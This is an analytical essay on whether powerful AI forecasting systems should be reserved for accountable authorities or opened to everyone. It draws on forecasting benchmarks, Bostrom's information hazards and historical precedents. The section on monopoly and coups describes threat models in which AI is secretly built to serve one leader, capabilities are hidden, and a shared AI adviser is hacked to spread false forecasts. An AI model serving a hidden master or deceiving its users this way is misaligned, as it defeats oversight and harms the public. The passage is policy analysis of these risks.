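# Who should have access to powerful forecasting and question-answering systems: restriction to accountable authorities, open access, and the rules between them

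## What forecasting systems can do and what it means to restrict them

A forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Until recently the best forecasts came from superforecasters, a small number of people whom researchers had identified by their records in forecasting tournaments. During 2026 AI systems matched them on several kinds of question. Anyone can use some of these systems for a few dollars, while others serve hedge funds, large companies and governments. The policy question is whether the most powerful forecasting and question-answering systems should be open to everyone, reserved for authorities who must answer for how they use them, or available to different users on different terms. People who argue about this often have different systems and different restrictions in mind.

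### Systems that only answer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by how they act on the world. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15*, sets out his types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign pursues objectives on its own, and those objectives may be long-term. If a river is rising, an oracle gives the chance that the levee will fail. A genie ordered to protect the town arranges the sandbags and then stops. A sovereign whose goal is the town's safety keeps acting without further orders.

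Bostrom did not think these lines were very firm, because each type could more or less imitate the others. For example, if an oracle will answer "which exact commands would shut down this power station?", a person who types in the commands can do most of what a genie would do. Even a pocket calculator is an oracle, in a very narrow field.

Much of the older debate about oracles concerned the machine's own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a system needs goals even to pick the right answers out of the many wrong ones. *Oracle AI*, a LessWrong wiki article, extends that argument to an oracle that turns everything around it into computing hardware to answer better. The dispute over access starts from Bostrom's simpler point that people might misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended.

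### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program called a "scaffold" that leads the model through a long research process. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes the leading forecasters as agents that search and read web pages for each question. They are oracles in the sense above, because they give an answer and somebody else decides what to do with it.

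In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried out FutureSearch's forecasting system for his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he wanted to know whether it would work. A forecasting question has to be precise enough that someone can later settle it, so he asked for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040.

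After two minutes, the program had launched three sub-agents (further runs of the model that split the research between them), read 16 websites and was checking whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes, it returned an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources.

The written reasoning that came with the number described several conditions that all had to hold. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines had failed. The project's own timetable put a product five to seven or more years away, which left little time for trials, approval and mass use before 2040. People might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so even a real halving would be hard to verify. The probability falls quickly when several conditions must all hold. If four independent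 conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 6%.

The fifty years of failure give a base rate, which is how often things of this kind have happened before. Forecasters rely heavily on base rates. The website Metaculus, where people post probabilities for public events, runs simple forecasting bots, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* prints the prompt they use. The model reads a summary of recent news, then writes down the time left before the outcome is known, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The model then gives a percentage. The bot runs the prompt five times and combines the results.

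Better systems do more at each step. They search, read, and search again based on what they found. They put the question to models from several companies. Many builders also recalibrate, which means comparing a system's past probabilities with what happened and making its new ones more or less extreme to correct for the difference. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the prize-winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament averaged about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others.

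A good part of forecasting skill is diligence. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes a question about an Ethiopian election for which Preseen's agent read Amharic results from the electoral board's PDFs. The author estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week.

Alexander also put his question about infections to Preseen's system, which returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how they read an ambiguous part of the wording. The agreement is encouraging, but I wouldn't rely on it, because all three drew on much the same public record and could be wrong together.

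 Nobody can check any of these figures before 2040, and a single question would prove little even then.

### How good they are

Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 7% forecast will score 0.005 if infections do not halve and 0.865 if they do. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts the average into a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, on which perfect foresight earns 100% and a constant forecast of 50% earns 50%. Metaculus instead uses the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. According to its *Scores FAQ*, its Peer score is 100 times the average gap between one forecaster's logarithm and everyone else's,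 so zero means average. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

Metaculus holds a four-month forecasting tournament on current events, the Metaculus Cup, three times a year. An AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth, so humans took third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring Cup.

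The Cup is an open contest, though, so its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison with its Pro forecasters, whom it picks for their records. Between January and April 2026, ten Pros and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are consistent with a small lead for either side. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Nine of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot, according to Metaculus.

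The other main evidence comes from ForecastBench, an automated benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from time series such as share prices, and half from "market" questions, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an example of a market question: whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Its July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

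"Indistinguishable" here means only that the test did not find a difference, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The *p*-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about four times in ten.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute concedes this in its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known outcomes skew towards the shortest forecast horizons.

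On market questions, the AI systems receive the current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark did worse than that price. None clearly beat it, so a system could score well on this half of the benchmark by copying the price. The superforecasters' median did not clearly beat the price either, so the comparison between them and the AI systems still stands, but it reveals less about independent judgment than the headline result suggests.

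None of these tests is conclusive alone, but they have different flaws and all suggest that the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people on short-range questions with clear answers.

### Where they are weak

Officials usually want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, for instance the probability of a particular death rate from a disease if the government makes vaccination compulsory. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander reported that about a year earlier the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. A proper benchmark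 was still some months away.

Even a good conditional forecast may not be what a decision-maker needs. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer might be yes merely because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then persists. The voter wants a causal forecast, which estimates how the election result itself would affect the economy.

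One remedy is to ask for many conditional forecasts at once and hold the other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine, though it costs more to run. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The institute is trying to measure causal forecasting in Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and watch what follows.

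Forecasters get little feedback on long-range forecasts, since a forecast for 2050 cannot be scored until 2050. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, although competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of well-known open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. Some experts regard these misses as a single correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a base rate and making small adjustments, fails in a field where the past is a poor guide. The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to use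 these systems to plan AI policy. Telling a model to assume fast progress does not seem to help, because it raises its estimates without working through the implications.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on series that grow faster than linearly and may suddenly change course, a pattern common in epidemics and finance, and found that more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of outcomes. Epidemics and financial crises are among the first things a government would ask about, so matching superforecasters on ForecastBench is a poor measure of what a health ministry or central bank would gain from exclusive use.

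### Four things a rule can restrict

"Restricting access" can mean limiting who may ask questions, what they may ask, who sees the answers and when, or who may act on them. Alexander's question about respiratory infections shows how much these limits differ.

A government might let only its health department question the system. The department could still publish every answer, so the public would keep the knowledge but lose the power to choose the questions. Alternatively, the system might stay open to everyone except on certain subjects. People could ask about the decline of colds, for example, but not which change to a virus would make it spread fastest.

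Limits on who sees an answer, and when, already exist on a small scale. Metaculus hides its users' combined forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions, because newcomers could otherwise score decently by copying it. By contrast, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes AI forecasts. Its page *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to human experts' probabilities.

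A limit on action restricts what people may do with knowledge but not who may have it. Under insider-trading law, for example, a drug company's staff may know a trial result before it is public, but they may not trade on it. The Metaculus Cup applies a similar limit on a small scale by letting bots compete but not win prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

A strict rule about who may ask for forecasts achieves little if the answers circulate freely, because a forecast is often a single number that anyone who has seen it can repeat. A rule about how people may act on forecasts can be hard to enforce, because somebody has to notice the action and connect it with the forecast.

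### Restriction by role and by consequence

Rules also differ in whether they restrict access by role or by consequence. Under restriction by role, access depends on who the user is, such as a public official or a member of a licensed profession. Prescription drugs are a familiar example, since doctors need a licence to prescribe them. Under restriction by consequence, access depends on what someone could do with the answer, regardless of who they are.

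Restriction by role is easier to run, because the provider checks a credential once and does not need to understand the questions. But the credential does not show what the user wants on a particular day, and the rule shuts out everyone without one, including people with harmless questions. Restriction by consequence avoids both problems but is harder to apply, since somebody has to judge each question by its possible uses. For example, a port doctor and a trader could ask the Cup's question about the hantavirus outbreak in identical words, the doctor to prepare beds and the trader to sell shares in cruise lines. The provider can also combine the two principles by opening ordinary questions to all and dangerous ones only to certain roles. In every case, the provider must keep the system on its own servers, an arrangement called structured access, because it cannot check who uses a copy it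 has given away.

### What makes an authority accountable

The case for restricting access by role usually rests on the claim that the people given access are accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or the press. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

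The definition describes a relationship, which a job title alone does not create. A minister is in general answerable to parliament, but one who consults a forecaster in secret is answerable to nobody for that consultation, because no member of parliament knows to ask about it. A private user can come closer to meeting the definition, though only for a narrow range of conduct. A licensed fund manager, for example, has a forum, a duty and a possible penalty, because a regulator can demand records, question the trades and withdraw the licence.

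Bovens's account also ties accountability to specific conduct. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that Mantic has worked for the British government. Parliament, the courts and the national auditors can all call that government to account. Whether any of them could do so over a particular forecast depends on details such as whether anyone kept a record of the question, who is entitled to read the record, and what would happen to an official who had asked the question for the wrong reason.

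## The case for reserving these systems for accountable authorities

People who want to restrict access to powerful forecasting systems usually start from the fact that some users have to explain their conduct to somebody, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, and others never will. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some answers give whoever holds them the power to harm or exploit other people.
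2. Those other people cannot protect themselves.
3. Parliaments, courts and auditors can make an authority answer for how it used what it learned. Nobody can do that to an anonymous user.
4. So access should follow answerability, and the more harm an answer could do, the more firmly its holder should be answerable to someone.

The second premise is much stronger for attacks than for transactions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a levee will fail within ten years, and the owner of a house behind it sells to a buyer who never asked for a forecast. The buyer loses badly, but could have asked the same question for a few dollars and offered less, so open access would have been a decent protection. Now suppose a saboteur asks which stretch of the levee is weakest. The residents can ask too, but the answer hardly helps them, because they would have to guard the levee every night to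 stop a single attack.

The third premise is about deterrence. Someone who cares only about money will refrain from misusing an answer if *p* × *L* > *G*, where *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of discovery and *L* the loss on discovery. If a trader can make $1 million from an outbreak forecast and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million. For an anonymous user *p* is close to zero, so no realistic penalty is large enough. An official whose questions are all logged is more likely to be caught, and could also lose their career.

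This reasoning fails in extreme cases. Punishment does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or someone who expects to seize power and escape judgment. The second possibility is the worry behind the coup argument for open access. Punishment also cannot undo an epidemic. For the worst harms, then, accountability matters mainly as a way of choosing whom to trust beforehand.

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because none of them counts what the excluded people lose.

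### What harm a true answer can do

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogues information hazards, which he defines as risks that arise from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, so inaccurate forecasts are a separate problem. Several of his categories fit forecasting well, but restricting access does not help with all of them.

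The most obvious information hazard is the enemy hazard, where information strengthens an adversary. For example, a militia might ask which week a peacekeeping force is most likely to withdraw. A competitiveness hazard can arise without anyone intending harm. A company that learns its rival's drug trial will probably fail can sign up the rival's customers first.

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. A forecast can convey such an idea even though it contains very little data. If someone describes four ways to make a virus spread faster, and the system gives one an 85% chance of working and each of the others 5%, that person has avoided perhaps years of failed experiments without receiving any instructions.

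An answer can create an attention hazard, by pointing an adversary to the most useful facts, even when every fact is already public. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do damage, so an adversary's hardest task may be finding the most effective ones. A system that ranks forty electrical substations by their chance of failing this winter has done that search. The hazard is particularly relevant to AI forecasters because they draw mostly on public web pages. The public availability of the underlying facts is a weak defence of an answer whose value lies in the ranking.

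Other hazards damage institutions. Some arrangements depend on what people expect of each other, and information that upsets those expectations creates what Bostrom calls a norm hazard. For example, a credible forecast that a bank has a 30% chance of failing may lead its depositors to withdraw their money.

Reserving the forecaster for authorities would help insurance markets, but only if neither insurers nor householders had access to it. If householders can find out whether their homes will flood and insurers cannot, the people at risk buy more cover, premiums rise, and those whose homes are safe drop out. Bostrom calls this an information asymmetry hazard. Giving insurers the same forecast removes the asymmetry but creates an unveiling hazard, because insurance also lets the lucky subsidise the unlucky, and the lucky join only because they do not yet know they will be lucky. Equal access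 therefore does not solve the problem for insurance as it did for the house buyer.

Reserving a system for accountable authorities sometimes does nothing, or makes things worse. A commitment hazard arises when having information weakens one's own ability to make a threat or a promise. Bostrom's example is a nuclear power that threatens to start a crisis which might get out of hand. The threat works because nobody knows how the crisis would end. If that government acquires a system that can predict the government's own behaviour in a crisis, and its rival finds out, the rival can reason that the government would be unlikely to start a crisis if it foresaw nuclear war. Any crisis it does start will therefore probably not end in nuclear war, so the rival has less reason to give way, even though it has never seen a forecast. Restricting access to the system does not prevent this, though keeping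 the system secret might.

Exclusive access also concentrates what Bostrom calls the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which knowledge makes its possessor a target. If only thirty officials can see whether a president is likely to survive the year, a blackmailer has only thirty people to consider. Even a system that works as designed can serve a bad purpose, which Bostrom calls the "information infrastructure misuse hazard". A government might ask which towns are most likely to protest next month and arrest the organisers first. Bostrom counts better prediction of unrest among the advances that could, in the worst case, help make totalitarian rule permanent.

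The last group of hazards affects the person who asks. Some people would rather not know roughly when they will die, and a forecast could spoil the years they have left. But they can choose not to ask, so this is a poor reason to let only officials use these systems.

The catalogue therefore supports the first premise, most strongly for answers that help someone attack. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, and he thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it.

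### Three versions of the proposal

The simplest version reserves the system for the state. A health ministry, a central bank and the armed forces could use it, and everyone else would rely on what those institutions chose to publish. This is attractive because bodies that oversee them already exist. But the first premise is only that some answers are dangerous, and most questions, like Alexander's about the common cold, are harmless. An advocate of closing the system therefore also has to claim that nobody can reliably separate the dangerous questions from the rest.

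A second version gives access to licensed professionals, such as doctors, engineers and fund managers, who can lose their livelihood for misconduct. OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model it announced in April 2026. Its *Request access* page limits the research preview to eligible institutions and lists legitimate scientific research among the conditions.

Here, though, a company is checking organisations, and no public body has licensed anyone. This kind of checking is also hard to extend. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has said that "legitimate" researchers are harder to define outside American institutions, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's version of a TIME magazine article. Many important questions also have no matching profession. For example, nobody keeps a register of people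 fit to ask about elections like the one that exists for doctors.

The third version lets anyone ask most questions and reserves only the high-consequence uses. Many chatbots already block questions about which mutations would make the COVID virus spread more easily, even when vaccine researchers ask them. James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that he found this frustrating but thought it was the right decision. Under the third version, vetted researchers could get the answer while the public could not.

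This version follows most directly from the premises, since it restricts only the answers that the first premise is about. It also burdens ordinary users least. Its practical weakness is that users may split a dangerous question into innocently worded parts.

There is also a positive argument for all three versions, which is that an authority can often act usefully on a forecast in ways a private person cannot, such as by closing a port or ordering vaccines. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that the institutions which prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats, and that frontier AI should give these defenders a real advantage. If attackers get the same model on the same day, the defenders have better tools but may be no further ahead of the attackers. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest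 in vetted access as an alternative to no access, but that interest does not determine whether the argument is sound.

### Why some people want the government to decide

Some supporters of restriction object that the companies themselves chose the limits on GPT-Rosalind and on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, another restricted model released that month. Connor Leahy, the US director of the advocacy group ControlAI, compared the decision to pollution in the TIME article of 24 April 2026, which is available in English in Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. Leahy said companies may not decide how much poison goes into a child's drinking water because "this is the government's decision". He allowed that people can argue about whether the government does the job well, but said the issue was "the separation of powers".

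Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, was less critical of the companies. He thought they were restricting their best models because they were sincerely worried about some of the capabilities. But he also said that government has a strong interest in managing this, and that he did not see how to avoid the need for government to step in.

Neither statement is a call for the state to be the only user, and Leahy's comparison with pollution suggests a different arrangement. A government limits pollution by setting a limit, inspecting factories and fining owners who exceed it, while the factories stay in their owners' hands. Similar public rules on access to forecasting systems might allow a great many private users. Someone could fully agree with Leahy about who should decide and still want nearly everyone to have access.

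Wildeford also said the line is hard to draw because cyber defence looks much like cyber attack, and scientific research looks much like making a bioweapon. As with the port doctor and the trader, the provider then has to consider who is asking instead of what they ask, which favours restriction by role.

### The Sibylline Books

The oldest well-documented precedent, and the closest, is Rome's control of the Sibylline Books, a collection of Greek verses. The Roman author Gellius records that a college of fifteen men consulted them on public matters, much as others would consult an oracle. According to EBSCO's summary of the Greek historian Dionysius, the Romans guarded no other possession, sacred or otherwise, so closely. They kept the books in a stone chest under the temple of Jupiter, and the Senate permitted consultation only in times of strife, after misfortune in war, or when a baffling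 omen had appeared.

The Senate also controlled the answers. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (39.15), announcing any of the verses to the people was unlawful unless the Senate had voted for it. Rome thus restricted who could ask, on what occasions, and who heard the result, far more than any modern forecasting law does.

The Romans at least told stories about harsh punishment for leaking the Sibylline Books. In one, translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Superbus buys the Sibylline Books; Marcus Acillius executed* (2016), people living nearby bribed a man named Marcus Acillius and copied part of the text. When the authorities found out, they put him in a leather sack and threw him into the sea.

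Harsh penalties did not stop a public official from breaking the rule when the stakes were high. In 56 BC the exiled king of Egypt wanted a Roman army to restore him to the throne. After lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the priests consulted the Sibylline Books and found a verse advising Rome to offer the king friendship but no large force. Rumours of the verse spread, and the tribune Gaius Cato feared that the Senate might suppress it. Acting in the name of the public, he brought the priests before a crowd and made them recite the verse without waiting for the Senate to approve its release.

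In *On Divination*, Cicero wanted the Sibylline books kept "under lock and key" because he thought that reading them freely encouraged superstition. He thought the verses were a clever composition, vague enough to fit any event, and therefore worthless as prophecy even though people believed them. Modern advocates of restriction are instead worried about systems that give correct answers.

He also mentions a rumour, which proved false, that one of the interpreters was about to tell the Senate that Rome would be safe only if Julius Caesar, who already ruled as a king, was given the title. This part of the story does apply to forecasting systems, because when only a few people can read the answers, the rest have no way to check what those few report.

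Two emperors later required witnesses when people consulted seers. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 56.25), Augustus's government in AD 11 forbade seers to prophesy to anyone alone, or about death even with others present. Suetonius, in the translation hosted by Perseids, writes that Tiberius banned private consultations of soothsayers without witnesses. These rules did not depend on rank, so a poor man could consult a seer if somebody else was in the room. The witness served roughly the same purpose as a query log does today.

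Tiberius seems to have imposed the ban to protect himself rather than the public. Suetonius lists it among the signs of the emperor's fear, and a forecast of an emperor's death is most useful to someone planning for what comes after it.

### Licensed weather and official earthquakes

Modern laws about forecasting mostly do not restrict who may seek a prediction. In Japan, a private business needs a permit from the head of the national weather agency to run a forecasting service, and the Japanese Law Translation's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952) has a chapter on certified weather forecasters. But the statutory extracts in the Japan Meteorological Agency's *気象業務法 抄録* define a forecast as the announcement of a prediction based on observations, so someone who runs a weather model at home and tells nobody has not made a forecast in the legal sense.

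The law is strictest about warnings. When the government extended it to earthquakes and volcanoes, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *気象業務法の一部を改正する法律案について* (2007) explained that others could forecast ground shaking or volcanic activity with a permit, but only the agency could issue warnings of either. Forecasting shaking here means estimating how hard each place will shake once the first faint tremor has arrived, not predicting that an earthquake will happen.

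The latest amendments, which took effect on 29 May 2026, deal with foreign companies that send forecasts into Japan over the internet. A foreign applicant must now name a representative or agent in Japan, and the agency can cancel the permit by a simplified procedure if that person cannot be found. Officials may also publish the names of unlicensed forecasters. The transport ministry's outline of the bill, *気象業務法及び水防法の一部を改正する法律案*, explains that this lets users avoid them.

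Weathernews (2026), a licensed Japanese forecaster, welcomed the change, which also burdens its unlicensed rivals, but it makes a fair argument that an AI assistant may repeat a forecast from an unlicensed service and the user will not know where it came from. The change also affects business customers. Japan Weather Association's *Weather Forecast Data for Business in Japan* (2026) advises companies that use forecast data in the country to review their suppliers' compliance.

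China restricts the announcement of earthquake predictions more tightly. Under its Law on Protecting Against and Mitigating Earthquake Disasters, as revised in 2008, the central government issues long- and medium-term predictions for the whole country, and provincial governments issue predictions for their own territory. Other people may work on earthquake prediction, but they must report any prediction in writing to the earthquake authorities, who register it and give them a receipt. They may publish and discuss their own research on long- and medium-term trends but may not otherwise spread predictions to the public.

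These laws support the case for restriction less than they might seem to. Japan's permit system guards against wrong forecasts reaching many people. Naming unlicensed forecasters is a sensible sanction there because it helps the public choose better forecasts. The argument for reserving AI forecasters is that a few people will abuse accurate forecasts. A ban on announcements does nothing to prevent this, because a saboteur or an insider trader doesn't want to announce anything. China's rule comes closer, since it sends one important kind of answer to the government first, but like Japan's it leaves everyone free to ask questions.

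The Japanese rule about representatives does carry over. Before a foreign forecaster may operate, it must have a representative within the state's reach who can answer for it, which puts the third premise into law. But the rule binds the supplier, so Japan or any other country could apply it to AI forecasting companies without denying any user access.

Legislators may have regulated announcements and ignored questions because announcements were easy to notice and few people had the instruments, data and trained staff to make a serious forecast. Cheap AI forecasters make serious forecasting available to many more people. The lack of modern laws against asking questions is therefore weak evidence that such laws would be a mistake, but advocates of restriction cannot cite the existing laws on announcements as proof that theirs would work.

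### The objection that officials misuse information too

The obvious objection is that officials also trade on secrets, favour their friends and pursue their opponents. Bostrom himself warns that restrictions on information "have often served special interests". He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to classified information is the chief source of many insiders' power, so they unsurprisingly see publication as a danger to national security. If only one agency could consult the best forecaster, it would have the same motive to call every answer sensitive.

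Defenders of restriction argue that a few known users are easier to watch than a crowd of unknown ones, even if officials are no better than other people. Suppose an auditor can read 200 questions a day. If 500 officials each ask four, ten auditors can read everything. A public service that receives 100 million questions a day would need half a million auditors, and they would still have to find out who the users were. Software can scan far more questions than a person can read, but somebody must still follow up on what it flags, and that is easier when the user is an official with a name, a superior and a stated reason for asking.

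That reply holds only if auditors can see the complete log, including questions that an official asked and then dropped because the answer was inconvenient. They also need to put questions to the system themselves, or they cannot tell whether an official reworded a question until the system gave the desired number. So the permitted group has to include people outside the government of the day, such as auditors, judges and the staff of opposition legislators. If ministers can refuse them access, the authority that controls the system is not accountable in practice.

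## The case for open access

If only one agency can consult the best forecaster, that agency also decides who may check its work. Supporters of open access would let anyone consult it. Some fear that a monopoly would help its owner seize power. Others argue that outsiders catch errors that insiders miss, that people should be able to question a system that helps decide what happens to them, or that a defence based on keeping AI scarce will fail when the scarcity ends. These arguments support quite different degrees of openness.

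### How a monopoly could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the power argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They write about AI far more capable than anything that existed at the time. Such systems would outperform top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and one company could run millions of copies.

Anyone taking over a country has always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them could refuse to help. AI could remove this check if it replaced those people and obeyed a single leader, or if its developer had secretly built it to serve someone. A small group might also take over just by having much better AI than everyone else, and this danger is directly relevant to who may use a forecaster.

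The monopoly would form in stages. First, the number of leading AI projects would shrink because training costs rise, a project that automates AI research may pull far ahead, and a government may merge projects to keep them secure. Then, as the systems become more dangerous, the remaining developers would keep them from the public and even from most of their own staff. A chief executive can demand an exemption for the sake of productivity, or a president for national security. Once AI does the research, the company no longer needs the human researchers who used its best models. A safety restriction can thus leave the strongest systems with the people best placed to misuse them. Those people may also be able to hide how good the systems are, since at the time no law required developers to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

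In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps its best systems for himself. He uses them to design the messages that win his party landslide elections. He also uses them to watch the population, pick which opponents to sue, and launch a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature, all without needing robot soldiers.

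Forecasting would help a president who wants to postpone an election at almost every step. The president needs to know how the supreme court would rule, which generals would refuse an order, and whether protests would be larger in March or August. Someone who can compare fifty possible moves can choose the one least likely to provoke resistance, then do the same for the next move.

Forecasts can also affect whether a coup succeeds, because people often give in to a coup they expect to win. In another scenario, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all the personnel at once that the coup has broad support. A colonel who would have resisted a coup with a 30% chance of success may stand aside if he believes the chance is 90%, and if enough colonels do so, the false forecast comes true.

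It is uncertain how much a better forecaster would help someone plotting a coup. Forethought concedes that it is unclear how far AI can surpass people at political strategy, where extra workers help less than in technological research. A leader with today's best AI forecaster has something like a panel of superforecasters that works in minutes. That would help a plotter, but it wouldn't be enough to win a coup. The argument therefore depends mostly on future systems, and on forecasting combined with persuasion and hacking.

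### Several holders or everyone?

The remedy that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose is to share capabilities, but they would share some much more widely than others.

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, under monitoring by several parties, and others later |
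| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors |
| Strategy, forecasting and persuasion | The public wherever possible, and otherwise many independent parties |

They think sharing strategy and forecasting with the public is unlikely to be catastrophic, except perhaps for extremely powerful persuasion. It could help defend against coups, because people could ask a forecaster how likely one is.

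If a developer does not release such a system, supporters of open access want it to give access to its board, many of its employees, auditors, legislators from several parties, trusted foreign officials, journalists and academics. These people should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives or, if that is impossible, at least be able to read the logs. Sharing the model alone may not be enough, because a system often does better with more computing power, and one user may be able to afford far more of it than the rest.

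This is a strong argument against a monopoly, but it doesn't show that everyone should have access. If the opposition, the courts and the national auditor can ask whatever the president can ask, the president has lost the exclusive advantage, and another 50 million users would not change much. The independence of those who have access matters more than their number. Giving ten agencies access does little good if the president appoints their heads and can dismiss them.

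One advantage of universal access is that it is harder to withdraw quietly. A president might cut off an auditor without anyone noticing for weeks, but millions of users would notice within minutes if they lost access. Universal access would not have helped in the scenario with the hacked adviser, because everyone who asked would have received the same false answer. Having several forecasters from different developers would protect against that.

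A comment under the LessWrong post *Falling AI costs and the proliferation of offensive* suggests dividing power within a single AI project instead of spreading it over several. The commenter compares this to nuclear weapons, which a government could in theory use to blackmail its own citizens, but the chain of command is so wide and complex that no one person can. The comparison works less well for forecasting, because one person can type a question and read the answer without the many people needed to launch a missile. An AI project would have to build in a similar chain, for instance by requiring two officials from different bodies to approve each sensitive question.

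Wide access could also help plotters outside the government. A group of officers could ask a forecasting system which barracks would stay neutral. With good hacking tools, they might also need fewer accomplices, which is a reason to treat hacking separately, as the table does. Loyal officers could ask the forecasting system the same questions, though they may not know that they need to.

### Catching a bad forecast

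One argument for open access is that it lets more people look for errors. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people can rely on a belief only if others have been free to try to refute it. A forecast that only one office can see may be wrong for years before anyone there has a reason to check it.

Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a tool to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases, according to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) makes a case for independent evaluation of AI companies' claims.

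More testers help because each one is likely to miss any particular flaw. If each tester independently has a 2% chance of finding a given flaw in a month, three auditors have a 94% chance of all missing it, while 200 testers have about a 2% chance (0.98²⁰⁰). Real testers are less independent, since they read the same papers and try the same tricks, but the gap is large enough that a good deal of overlap wouldn't close it.

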